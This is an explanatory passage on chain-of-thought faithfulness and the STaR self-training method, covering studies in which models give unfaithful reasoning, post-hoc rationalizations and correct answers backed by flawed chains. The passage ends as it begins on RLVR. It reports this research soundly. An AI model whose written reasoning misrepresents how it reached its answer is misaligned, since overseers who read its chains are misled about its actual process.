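Hints and edited chains are artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without either. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. They asked each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model was far more accurate on one version than the other and its errors matched a general tendency to answer yes or no to questions of that type.

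The rates ranged from 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a long chain. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, because India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When the two places were swapped, the correct answer was yes, but it answered no again in 126 of 200 attempts. Its reasoning in the printed example was that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

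One explanation is that the model leans towards an answer and then finds an argument for it. Another is that the wording affects which facts the model recalls, in which case the chain could still be an accurate record. In about half of the flagged pairs, only the stated facts changed, so either explanation is possible. In about 18%, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, which fits the first explanation better. A person who sees only one answer from a pair can't notice the pattern.

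The Putnam shortcut described earlier, where Claude tried one set of numbers and then ruled out every other case, comes from the same study. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for such steps in correct answers to 215 competition problems whose answers are hard to guess. When models solved the affected problems again, shortcuts appeared in 65% of the new solutions, compared with a baseline of 18.8%, so they are not just random slips. The researchers consider these chains unfaithful because the stronger models classified the same steps as illogical when prompted to evaluate them. But the models may be more careful when checking steps than when writing them, in which case the chain would faithfully record careless reasoning.

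### When the task needs the chain

Several researchers think that results like these make chains look less trustworthy than they are. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests treating the chain more as a scratchpad for memory and planning than as the model's account of its own reasoning. On this view, we shouldn't expect the chain to include every influence on the answer, and most safety work may not need it to. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that the statements in a chain generally serve a purpose, and that mentioning a hint may serve none. It also argues that chains that leave out a hint are often more than justifications made up afterwards.

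If the chain is a scratchpad, it should be most informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. A person who multiplies two long numbers by hand has to write down the partial products, so a reader can see the calculation. Du and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Their own results support this, since nearly every solution to the hardest competition problems had at least one consequential step, while fewer solutions did on easier tests. In Lanham and colleagues' experiments, too, the model relied most on its chain in the algebra test, where writing out the steps raised its accuracy from 28% to 43%.

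Anthropic found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, which seems to contradict this. But a hint that contains the answer makes a hard question easy, so the model no longer needs to reason. Du and colleagues saw this effect when they asked a small model to judge who was in the wrong in 100 personal disputes. The share of its chains that contained a consequential step fell from 58% to 15% when the prompt suggested an answer. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions weren't hard enough to require a chain of thought, so the low rates it found may not carry over to tasks that do require one.

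The argument from necessity is good but limited. A reader usually can't tell whether a model needs its chain for a particular task, and that changes as models improve. Most people need written steps for six-digit addition, but GPT-3.5 did it better without them. A model may also need only some of the steps in its chain. To find that n = 1 is the answer to the Putnam problem, it may have to try small cases, and its chain may record those faithfully. But it can give the same answer without proving that every larger n fails, so the chain may still lack a real justification for the answer.

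### How a model can learn to skip its own steps

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained very small models from scratch to see how a model might come to ignore what it writes. Each training example had a question, one intermediate step and an answer, such as:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The answer is 96 because the arithmetic wraps around at 97, like a clock with 97 hours, which turns −1 into 96. The models learned by predicting the next token, as language models do in the first stage of training.

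The researchers then put random numbers into some of the questions and steps but left the original answer in place. If the step above becomes 40 − 19, a model that follows it will wrongly predict 21, while a model that ignores it and works from the question will correctly predict 96. The more often the steps are wrong, the more a model gains by ignoring them.

Working from the question is harder to learn, though, because the model has to multiply and subtract at once instead of just subtracting. So the models learned to follow the step first, and if errors in the steps were rare enough, they continued to do so. With more errors, they moved on to another strategy:

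| Questions with a random number | Steps with a random number | How the model answered at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | It followed the written step. |
| 10% | 10% | It used both, and was very uncertain when they disagreed. |
| 1% | 10% | It worked from the question and mostly ignored the step. |

The model in the last row used the other two strategies first. By the end it still wrote a step before each answer, but the step had little effect on the answer. When Wang and colleagues made the questions harder, so that skipping the step meant doing more at once, it took more errors before the models began to skip it.

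The examples with corrupted steps are the simplest form of reasoning inconsistency, and a model trained on enough of them learns not to follow the steps. The models were tiny, the chains had a single step, and the training didn't include reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows how this could happen in a large model but doesn't establish that it does.

### What a reader can infer from a sound-looking chain

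If a reader can check every step, a sound chain is a good reason to accept the answer, however the model arrived at it. The two-line calculation of the triangle's perimeter proves that it is 30 centimetres, even if the model recalled the answer from training. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain is often more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones. That is right for most readers, who check only some of the steps or can't judge them. It also applies to questions where a chain can include some considerations and omit others, because the selection can be one-sided even if every statement is true.

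A sound chain is much weaker evidence that the next answer will be correct. If the model remembered the 30, it may fail on a triangle with less familiar sides, and if a hint supplied the answer, it may fail without the hint. A chain can also leave out something that influenced the answer, as the tests with correct hints suggest. A chain that mentions a hint is more informative, though the model may have cited the hint only as confirmation.

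Finding out how a model reaches its answers requires varying the question, for example by changing the numbers, reversing a comparison or removing a suspected hint. If the answer changes when it shouldn't, or doesn't change when it should, the written steps can't be the whole explanation.

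## How does STaR train a model on its own reasoning?

The experiments so far examined chains that models already wrote. Training can change what a model writes, but teaching it to reason in steps normally takes many worked examples. In 2022, researchers had large collections of questions with correct answers, but few included the reasoning in between. Wei and colleagues noted that writing many good chains takes a lot of work. Their method needed only a few examples in the prompt, but it improved answers only in models with around 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than without them.

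In *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had the model write its own training examples. The method needs a large set of questions with known answers and about ten handwritten chains of reasoning. The model attempts every question, and the attempts that reach the correct answer become its training data.

### The algorithm

STaR repeats the following round. Fine-tuning, in step 5, means training an existing model further on a smaller, selected set of texts.

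1. Put the handwritten examples before each question and have the model write a chain and an answer.
2. Keep the chain if its answer matches the known one. This rule is the answer filter.
3. Return to each question the model got wrong, mark the correct answer as a hint, and ask for a new chain. This step is called rationalization. Keep the new chain if it ends in the correct answer.
4. Remove the hint from the training text, as if the model had found the answer without it.
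5. Fine-tune the original model on all the chains from steps 2 and 3.
6. Start the next round with the fine-tuned model, and stop when accuracy no longer improves.

Without step 3, the model would never train on the questions it fails, and progress would end once it stopped solving new ones.

In steps 1 and 3, the model writes one chain per question, always taking the most likely next token. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling tokens more randomly, but this produced more correct answers from incorrect reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

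Step 5 always starts training from the original model to avoid overfitting, which is when a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Each round therefore affects the next only through the chains that its model writes. The first round trains for 40 updates, and each later round trains for 20% more than the one before.

### One question through a full round

CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. One question is how a dog is likely to communicate with another dog, and the options are "reproduce", "bark", "do many things", "clone" and "jump up".

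In the first round, the prompt for GPT-J, the model used in these experiments, contained ten solved questions followed by this one. GPT-J wrote a chain of reasoning and chose a wrong option, so the filter discarded the attempt.

GPT-J then received the question again with "CORRECT" next to "bark". This time it wrote that the answer must be a way for one dog to communicate with another, that "dogs bark to communicate with each other", and that the answer is therefore "bark". This matched the known answer, so the chain passed the filter.

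The training text contains the question, the five options without the mark, the new chain and the answer. The original GPT-J trains on this text together with thousands of others, most of them from questions it got right without help. In the second round, the fine-tuned model attempts the dog question without a hint. If it succeeds, its own chain replaces the hinted one.

The reasoning about barking is sound, but GPT-J got the question wrong until it was given the answer. This resembles the earlier experiments with correct hints, in which models wrote good arguments without mentioning the hint. STaR deliberately prompts the model for such arguments, then trains it to write them. After training, the model has to answer without a hint, so it may come to rely on the reasoning steps.

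### The objective and its gradient

The mathematics behind STaR treats the chain as a hidden variable. The dataset contains the question x and the correct answer y, but not the chain r that leads from one to the other. The model's chance of answering y is a sum over every chain it could write:

p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

Here p(r | x) is the chance that the model writes chain r, and p(y | x, r) is the chance that it then answers y. There are too many possible chains to compute the sum, so STaR uses estimates from sampled chains.

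A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The objective J is the expected reward, added up over all the questions:

J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) ]

In this formula, ŷᵢ is the model's answer to question i, and 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) equals 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. E is the average over everything the model might write, so J is the number of questions the model gets right on average.

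Training needs the gradient of J, written ∇J, which gives the effect on J of a small change in each parameter. Such a change makes some chains more likely and others less likely. The identity ∇p = p · ∇log p turns the sum of these effects into an average over samples:

∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇log p(ŷᵢ, r̂ᵢ | xᵢ) ]

The factor ∇log p is the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning moves the parameters to make the sampled chain r̂ᵢ and its answer more likely. The factor in front of it is the answer filter, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model is fine-tuned only on attempts with correct answers.

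Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show more generally that whenever the reward is 0 or 1, reinforcement learning on a language model looks like supervised training, except that the model writes its own examples. RLVR, the later method in which a program checks the final answer, starts from the same expected reward.

Nothing in J refers to the steps. A flawed chain with a correct answer has the same weight as a sound one.

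STaR only approximates the formula. Following it exactly would require random samples, with new ones drawn after every update. STaR instead takes the single chain described above and trains on the same set many times before replacing it.

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* that the objective also favours easy questions. By the same identity, the gradient of p(y | x) is p(y | x) times the gradient of log p(y | x). The gradient of the logarithm is therefore multiplied by 0.01 for a question that the model answers correctly 1% of the time, and by 0.5 for one that it answers correctly half the time. Phan and colleagues maximise the logarithm instead, which removes this factor. Davis and Recht show that sampling many chains per question and averaging over the correct ones comes close to maximising the logarithm. The imbalance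 is most abrupt with only one chain per question, because the question then counts fully if that attempt succeeds and not at all if it fails.

STaR needs a model that can already solve some problems, because it trains the model on its own reasoning that led to correct answers. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't start learning this way even on addition. *RL-STaR* (2024) proves that, in a simplified setting, a model that starts out competent enough will eventually reach the best possible reasoning.

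### What the hint changes

Rationalization is STaR's remedy for the questions that would otherwise count for nothing. In the notation above, the model normally draws its chains from p(r | x), the chains it would write after seeing only the question. With the hint, Zelikman and colleagues describe it as drawing from p(r | x, y), the chains that go with this question and this answer. Bayes' rule connects the two:

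p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) / p(y | x)

If each chain ends by stating its answer, p(y | x, r) is 1 for chains that end in y and 0 otherwise. Then p(r | x, y) is the model's own distribution over chains, restricted to those with the correct answer. One could collect these chains without a hint by sampling until an attempt succeeds, but for a question the model gets right 2% of the time, this would take 50 attempts on average, while one attempt may be enough with the hint.

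But a model that sees the answer doesn't necessarily sample chains from p(r | x, y). It may write arguments it would almost never produce from the question alone. Weighting each sample can correct for this mismatch, but STaR counts every hinted chain equally.

Zelikman and colleagues suggest that the hint lets the model reason backwards from the answer. But when Phan and colleagues trained a model to write chains with the answer in view, it learned to write almost what it would have written without the answer, including the mistakes, and then put the correct answer at the end. In one run, the text before the final answer differed from the unhinted model's by 0.61 nats, a unit for the difference between two probability distributions, while the final answer differed by 42.5 nats. Phan and colleagues were testing another training method, and GPT-J may not have behaved the same way, but the answer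 filter would accept these chains too.

The word "rationalization" comes from Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), who used it in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* for explanations a model writes after choosing its answer. They said such explanations can't be considered commonsense reasoning, because the model already has the answer. STaR puts the explanation before the answer and trains the model on it as reasoning.

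### Results on GPT-J

Zelikman and colleagues chose GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, partly because its weights and training code were public. They tested STaR on CommonsenseQA, addition and school-level word problems.

CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so random guessing gets about 20% right. The model trained on up to 9,741 questions and was scored on another 1,221. "Few-shot" means the model's prompt contained a few examples, but the model was not trained on the task.

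| Model and method | Accuracy | Share of training questions used |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, few-shot, answers only | 20.9% | almost none |
| GPT-J, few-shot, with chains | 36.6% | almost none |
| LaMDA (137 billion parameters), few-shot, with chains | 55.6% | almost none |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-J, STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-J, STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 86.7% |
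| GPT-3 (30 times larger), fine-tuned on answers alone | 73.0% | 100% |

STaR scored 12.5 percentage points higher than the same model fine-tuned on answers alone, although it used fewer of the questions. It also came within half a percentage point, or about six questions, of a model 30 times its size. The comparison may slightly favour STaR because Zelikman and colleagues ran it until accuracy levelled off and reported the best result.

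A good part of the gain depended on including the handwritten examples in the training text. When they were left out, STaR scored 60.9% without rationalization, hardly better than fine-tuning on answers, and 69.9% with it. Rationalization therefore added 9 points in that version and 3.7 in the final one, where hinted chains covered 8.5% of the training questions.

For addition, the model adds column by column from the right and records each carry in its chain. With 624 + 259, it writes 3 and carries 1, then writes 8 in each of the other two columns, which gives 883. After 16 rounds of STaR on numbers of up to five digits, the model got 89.5% of the sums right, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without chains.

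At the start, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, even with examples in the prompt. Without rationalization, it learned in stages and generally did badly on sums of one length until it could do those one digit shorter. With the hints that rationalization provides, it improved on several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums reached 32% after one round. When the researchers later added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many with nine or ten digits, lengths it had never seen, but training became less stable.

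The GSM8K word problems were much harder for GPT-J. It solved 3.1% with chains in the prompt, 5.8% after fine-tuning on answers alone, 10.1% after STaR without rationalization and 10.7% with it. Rationalization added about eight correct answers on the 1,319 test problems, after ten additional rounds. Hints did little here because GPT-J rarely wrote a chain that led to the answer, even when the hint gave the answer. Hinted chains covered only 0.5% of the training problems, or about 37.

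These scores are now of historical interest. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), a model with 4 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-J, solves 87.8% of GSM8K. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that another 4-billion-parameter model scores 82.5% on 200 CommonsenseQA questions, and that a 27-billion-parameter model scores 91%. Researchers still use STaR for comparison, and it is the main iterative baseline in *EpiCaR* (2026).

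Phan and colleagues reran STaR on PaLM 2-M, a stronger Google model, and got less favourable results. On GSM8K, STaR reached 53.5%, below the 58.6% from training on human-written chains. Sampling four chains per question at random and training on the correct ones gave 77.9%. On 27 other tasks, most with only 150 training questions, STaR averaged 62%, while training on answers alone gave 70.4%. On CommonsenseQA, STaR had beaten training on answers alone.

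Their explanation is that the model memorised its reasoning chains, so taking the most likely token at each step reproduced nearly the same chains in the next round, and the questions it had failed stayed unsolved. At the end of training, STaR still had no chain with a correct answer for about a fifth of the GSM8K training problems.

The success of random sampling contradicts what Zelikman and colleagues found with GPT-J. Phan and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes good chains more often from the start, so random sampling adds fewer bad ones. But they were proposing a competing method, and they trained only a set of numbers placed before the prompt, not the model's own parameters. Their results are therefore better evidence about STaR's single, slowly changing set of chains than about training on correct answers in general.

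### Did the chains get better?

Higher accuracy doesn't show that the reasoning improved. STaR assumes that chains leading to correct answers are better on average than chains leading to wrong ones, and never checks the steps. Zelikman and colleagues made the modest claim that STaR can improve the quality of a model's chains, and they also published examples of correct answers with poor reasoning.

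Training visibly improved some of GPT-J's reasoning. One question asks what many people who prided themselves on being a wealth of knowledge chose to attend. Before training, GPT-J wrote that the answer must be a place where people go to learn, then named "university" without connecting the two. After training, it added that universities are such places. In a GSM8K problem, a van carries 180 bottles of cider, beer or a mixture, and the driver leaves half of each kind at the first house. The reference solution works out each kind separately and adds 20, 40 and 30. The trained model halved 180 to get the same total, 90.

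To test the claim more systematically, the researchers randomly picked 50 CommonsenseQA questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before training, when prompted with examples, and after STaR without rationalization. Each question came with three explanations in random order: one GPT-J generated before training, one it generated after, and one written by a person, from Rajani and colleagues' collection. Twenty crowdworkers each ranked the explanations for ten questions by how well they justified the correct answer.

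The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank STaR's chain above the earlier one than below it (p = .039). This is a small preference, about 57% against 43%. If there were no real preference, a difference at least this large would arise about 4% of the time, so this result from 20 people is fairly weak evidence.

Raters were also 74% more likely to prefer STaR's chains to the human explanations (p < .001), but the human explanations were a weak comparison. Rajani and colleagues had paid crowdworkers to write them and acknowledged that many remained noisy after quality checks. For a question about where fungus grows, with the answer "cave", the human explanation was that rivers flow through valleys. Zelikman and colleagues said they didn't believe the result showed that STaR's explanations were at human level.

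The comparison is also limited because both versions of the model had answered all 50 questions correctly. It therefore leaves out the questions that only the trained model could solve, where new reasoning would matter most. It also leaves out every chain from the version with rationalization, which had the highest accuracy.

The raters also knew the correct answer and judged how well each text supported it, so their rankings measure plausibility rather than soundness. Some of STaR's chains were flawed. For a question about the result of civil action, the earlier chain said that civil action leads to a lawsuit and therefore to court. STaR's chain reached the same answer by saying that people who go to court are likely to have hurt feelings, which doesn't support that answer.

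The raters also could not tell whether the model had used the steps it wrote. Zelikman and colleagues say that it is "difficult, if not impossible" to ensure that the chains reflect the model's internal processing. As evidence that the chains contribute to its answers, they cite STaR's better performance than the same model trained on answers alone, but this comparison shows only that the chains help on average.

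## Why does STaR keep some incorrect reasoning?

STaR keeps a reasoning chain if its final answer is correct, so flawed chains that reach the correct answer enter the training data along with sound ones. The number of flawed chains it keeps depends on how often the model reasons soundly and how easily it can reach the correct answer without sound reasoning.

### How much the answer filter lets through

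Let p be the share of the model's chains that are sound, α the chance that a sound chain ends in the correct answer, and β the chance that a flawed one does. Then pα of all chains are sound with a correct answer, and (1 − p)β are flawed with a correct answer. The filter keeps both groups, so the flawed share of what it keeps is:

(1 − p)β / (pα + (1 − p)β)

If 500 of 1,000 chains are sound and α = 0.95, the filter keeps 475 sound chains. α is below 1 because a model sometimes reasons correctly and then gives the wrong answer. If the questions have five options and flawed reasoning does no better than guessing, the filter also keeps 100 of the 500 flawed chains, which make up 17% of the training data (100/575). The table gives the flawed share for other values, with α fixed at 0.95.

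| Sound chains before filtering | Lucky answers rare (β = 0.01) | Five options (β = 0.2) | Two options (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 46% | 68% |
| 50% | 1% | 17% | 34% |
| 80% | 0.3% | 5% | 12% |

The calculation assumes that all questions are alike and that every flawed chain is equally likely to reach the right answer. In practice, a chain with a harmless slip reaches it far more often than a guess does. Zelikman and colleagues also note that simple tricks, such as picking an option similar in meaning to the question, get about 30% of CommonsenseQA right without any reasoning. Setting β to 0.3 raises the 17% to 24%. Tempting wrong options can push β below the guessing rate.

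Flawed chains also come disproportionately from hard questions. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, derive this from nearly the same formula, with α set to 1, and then test it. They grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted one, and had human experts re-examine a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts rejected 28% of the solutions when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. These figures exclude problems that the model always solves, so the flawed share of a whole training set would be lower. Two language models also graded the solutions. One found only about half as many false positives as the experts, and the other about a quarter as many.

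Training on flawed reasoning can limit how much a model improves. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) tested this on logic problems, using a tool that certifies a model's deductions. One round of training on every tool-guided solution with a correct answer raised accuracy from 72% to 80%, though some of those solutions were a few steps of reasoning followed by a guess. Training only on solutions with certified reasoning raised accuracy to 86%.

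### What repeated training could do

The flawed share may shrink over several rounds. If the fine-tuned model writes sound and flawed chains in the same proportions as its training data, each round multiplies the ratio of sound to flawed chains by α/β, which is 4.75 in the five-option example. The flawed share then falls from 50% to 17%, 4% and 1% over three rounds. *RL-STaR* proves a similar result for its simplified setting, where incorrect steps become less and less likely to enter the training data.

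But filtering by final answer removes flawed chains only if they reach the right answer less often than sound ones, and some don't. Suppose 50% of the chains are sound, 40% are guesses, and 10% use an invalid shortcut that gives the right answer as often as sound reasoning does, like the "longer leg + 1" rule for the hypotenuse of familiar right triangles. The filter keeps the shortcut as often as sound reasoning, so as the guesses gradually disappear, the shortcut's share grows from 10% to almost 17%.

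β may also rise during training. The model trains on the answers as well as the chains, so it can learn to produce the right answer whatever it has written before it. Whether the chains improve in practice therefore has to be measured, as DeepMind researchers did in 2022 when they checked the trace error of models trained in this way.

### Random sampling and guessing

Zelikman and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried more random sampling as an alternative to rationalization. With sampling temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 (a higher temperature makes token choice more random), the trained models were consistently worse than those from STaR without rationalization. They attribute this to training on correct answers reached through bad reasoning, which they say keeps a model from generalising.

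The effect was clearest in addition, where the chains became meaningless and learning stalled. A wrong chain in column addition almost always gives a wrong sum, so β should be tiny, but p was tiny too, since GPT-J initially got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. If p and β are both 0.01, the formula gives a flawed share of 51%. The model trained on sums alone scored 76.3%, so GPT-J could also learn to add without using its chain, and a meaningless chain would then no longer prevent a correct answer. Zelikman and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

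"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" lists a high rate of lucky answers among the method's limitations. Yes-or-no questions, for example, yield many poor chains of reasoning, and the paper leaves how to filter them out as an open problem.

### Flawed chains with correct answers

The appendix to the STaR paper includes flawed reasoning chains from CommonsenseQA that all reach correct answers. Zelikman and colleagues sort them by type but don't count them, so the examples don't show how common each type is.

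Some of the chains contain almost no reasoning. One question asks where a person can gain knowledge other than at school or from text, and the model restates the question and answers "meeting". Another asks what someone might get from learning about science, and the model writes that learning about science would increase knowledge, so the answer is "increased knowledge". This second chain is true, and many people would say much the same, but it doesn't explain the answer.

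Other chains of reasoning beg the question. In one example, a singer on a stage catches his foot on a wire, and the model must choose what small thing happens to him. Its chain begins, "The answer must be something that would cause the singer to stumble." The correct option is "stumble", so the model has assumed its conclusion in the first line.

In a red herring, the model makes a true statement that is irrelevant to the answer. For example, when asked what a small dog is likely to be barking up after a squirrel has run home, the model writes "Squirrels are not small dogs" and then concludes that the answer is "tree". A grader who only looked for false statements would pass this reasoning, even though the conclusion doesn't follow.

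The model also invents facts about the situation. For a question about what might happen to a bottle after a person hits it and hurts their hand, the model writes that the bottle is broken.

In one example, Billy bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model writes that people can wait for flights at an airport and then answers "train station", so here the text alone shows that the argument did not produce the answer. This happened in experiments that left the hint in some training examples so that the model could still use hints in later rounds. The model learned that the option marked by the hint was always correct and copied it.

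The airport is also arguably the better answer. Zelikman and colleagues cite this question as an example of ambiguity in the dataset and call the official answer surprising. The filter accepts this contradictory chain but would reject one that argued for the airport and answered "airport".

### The dispute over rationalization

In rationalization, the model justifies an answer that it failed to reach on its own. This lets it learn faster and from harder questions, with less computation than repeated sampling. Knowing the answer can also help the model find a valid argument for it, just as knowing that a result is true can help a mathematician prove it. *ExPO* (2025) gives an example in which seeing the answer to a hard problem let a model find the key step. It also reports that explanations written with the answer available often contain more correct steps than the model's ordinary attempts.

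Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) dropped rationalization in *Beyond Human Data* because, in preliminary experiments, it substantially increased the number of correct answers with incorrect reasoning. They give no figures for these experiments.

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test. The researchers had Qwen3-8B solve 935 mathematics problems under two conditions. In the first, it saw only the problem, and in the second, it also saw the answer and was asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only chains with correct answers and trained one copy of the model on each set.

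| Test | Trained on chains written without the answer | Trained on chains written with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school level) | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition level) | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME 2024–2025 (harder competition) | 71.7% | 44.4% |

The model had scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any training, so training on the second set made it worse. The chains written with the answer were shorter, but this didn't cause the drop, because when Lee and colleagues cut the other chains to match, the score of the model trained on them stayed at 95.0%.

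Most of the damage came from the request to argue towards the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive the result first, the trained model scored 90.7% on MATH-500, and two more neutral prompts raised the score to about 94%. With the original request, 47% of the chains stated the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 27% without it. Training only on these early-answer chains gave a score of 64.2%, while training on the rest gave 86.2%. The trained model also learned to state an answer early on new problems, where it had no answer to copy. It then wrote longer responses and ran out of space more often before finishing.

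STaR uses hints more sparingly than this experiment did, and GPT-J was a weak model with much to gain. Lee and colleagues also found no loss on multiple-choice tests, which ask the model to select an option rather than derive a result. Rationalization could therefore have helped on CommonsenseQA and still be harmful in mathematics. The experiment also doesn't show that the harmful chains were flawed. Lee and colleagues describe them as plausible at every step, so a filter that checked each step might keep them.

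Telling the model to avoid the answer doesn't seem to help. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, found that this instruction made the wording of the chain less similar to the answer but increased the answer's influence on how the chain developed. They attribute this to the model having to keep track of the answer to avoid it.

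In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing a model the correct answer improves its reasoning. Their pilot study gave four recent models two kinds of task, with and without the answer. When the models looked for mistakes in existing reasoning chains, 11 of 12 comparisons, covering three types of mistake for each model, showed no significant difference. The models also wrote their own chains for 125 problems from each of four datasets, which automatic measures then scored. Seeing the answer had no consistent effect on two datasets and slightly lowered all four models' scores on GSM8K. Scores rose on CosmosQA, a reading test, but the scoring compared each chain with the correct option, so a model could gain by repeating the answer it had been shown.

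The study by Ling and colleagues is too narrow to establish their conclusion that reasoning flaws don't come from uncertainty about the answer. Recent models solve most GSM8K problems unaided, so the answer gives them little new information, whereas STaR shows the answer only after the model has failed. Finding mistakes in someone else's chain of thought is also a different task from writing one, and the study didn't train any models on the results. It is still evidence against the idea that a hint reliably produces better reasoning.

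Rao and colleagues kept the hint but added a check. They show the model its failed attempt and the correct answer, and ask for a corrected chain. They then remove the final answer from the new chain and have the model complete it. If the model doesn't reach the correct answer again, they discard the chain. This would probably catch the train station example, because the argument leads to the airport. Passing the check doesn't prove that the reasoning strictly entails the answer, although Rao and colleagues say it does. The singer's chain would pass because it contains its own conclusion, and so would a bad chain for any question the model can answer without it.

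### What STaR's successors changed

Later methods changed how the model produces its chains and which ones it learns from, but rarely changed what counts as a good chain. In ReST-EM, Singh and colleagues replaced STaR's single attempt and hint with many random attempts per question. The name comes from expectation-maximization, which alternates between filling in missing data (here, the chains) and fitting the model to it. ReST-EM still accepts a mathematics solution whenever its final answer is correct, and a program whenever it passes its tests. On competition mathematics and programming, Google's PaLM 2 models did better after this training than after training on human-written solutions, although the gains faded after a couple of rounds. *AdaSTaR* (2025) lists several other successors that also sample more and leave out rationalization.

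*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses the failed attempts that STaR throws away. It trains a second model, the verifier, on pairs of solutions to the same problem, teaching it to prefer the one with the correct answer over the one with the wrong answer. The main model then writes many candidate solutions to each new problem, and the verifier selects one. This raised accuracy by 4 to 17 percentage points over earlier methods on mathematics and programming tests.

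The verifier learns from the same answer check as the main model. In the five-option example, 17% of the solutions labelled correct would be flawed, and about 6% of those labelled incorrect would be sound. The verifier may still learn to favour sound reasoning, because it is more common among the correct answers. But when one flawed solution reaches the correct answer by chance and another doesn't, the verifier learns to prefer the first. This matters less on GSM8K, one of the tests Hosseini and colleagues used, because flawed solutions rarely reach the correct answer there.

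TRICE, which Phan and colleagues proposed in place of STaR, stores one successful chain for each question and replaces it whenever a new attempt succeeds. It also learns from failures by making unsuccessful chains less likely. On GSM8K it reached 74.7%, compared with 53.5% for STaR, and found a successful chain for nearly 99% of the training problems. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes gets correct answers for the wrong reasons. They say this didn't prevent improvement on most tasks, but they formally evaluated only the answers, not the reasoning. One alternative they tried gave more weight to shorter chains during training, and the model sometimes ended up writing no chain at all.

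*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) removes the answer key. The model writes a short hidden "thought" after each token of ordinary web text, then predicts the text that follows. Training rewards a thought if it makes the real continuation more likely than the other thoughts sampled at that point do. After this training, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA and from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, without any training on those tasks.

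This reward has some connection to faithfulness, because a thought must affect the model's predictions to earn it, but none to soundness. One of the helpful thoughts that Zelikman, Harik and colleagues print is part of a chemical equation, cut off at the arrow. The fragment is neither sound nor flawed, but it helped the model predict that the next words would be about heating magnesium. They add in their ethics statement that nothing stops the model from adopting harmful or biased reasoning if it is useful, and that many such concerns also apply to STaR.

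*EpiCaR* argues that training only on successes also generally makes models less well calibrated. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The researchers asked models whether their own answers were correct, took the probability of "yes" as the model's confidence, and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For Qwen3-4B, STaR raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 40.7% to 43.2%, but the gap grew from 0.093 to 0.273. The results varied by model, however. The gap hardly changed for the three Llama 3 models and shrank slightly for Qwen3-8B, from 0.196 to 0.179. Although the gap grew for Qwen3-4B, the model became better at giving its correct answers more confidence than its wrong ones.

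Their remedy is to also train the model to judge its own attempts, including failed ones. This halved Qwen3-4B's gap to 0.137, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B had a gap of 0.297, compared with 0.124 under STaR. The training label is "yes" for every attempt with a correct answer, so the model also learns to be confident in flawed reasoning that happens to reach one.

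## Does reinforcement learning on final answers make the reasoning sound?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is now a standard part of training models to reason. Like STaR, it rewards a chain of thought whenever the final answer is correct, even if the steps are wrong. Researchers disagree about whether this training makes the reasoning sounder anyway.

### How RLVR works

The model attempts a question, and a program returns a reward of 1 or 0. For math questions, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for programming questions, it runs tests on the code.

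STaR trains only on successful attempts and restarts from the original model each round. RLVR samples a group of attempts per question, often 8 or 16, and trains the model on both the successes and the failures. It keeps updating the same model on fresh attempts.

In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the version that DeepSeek used for R1, each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

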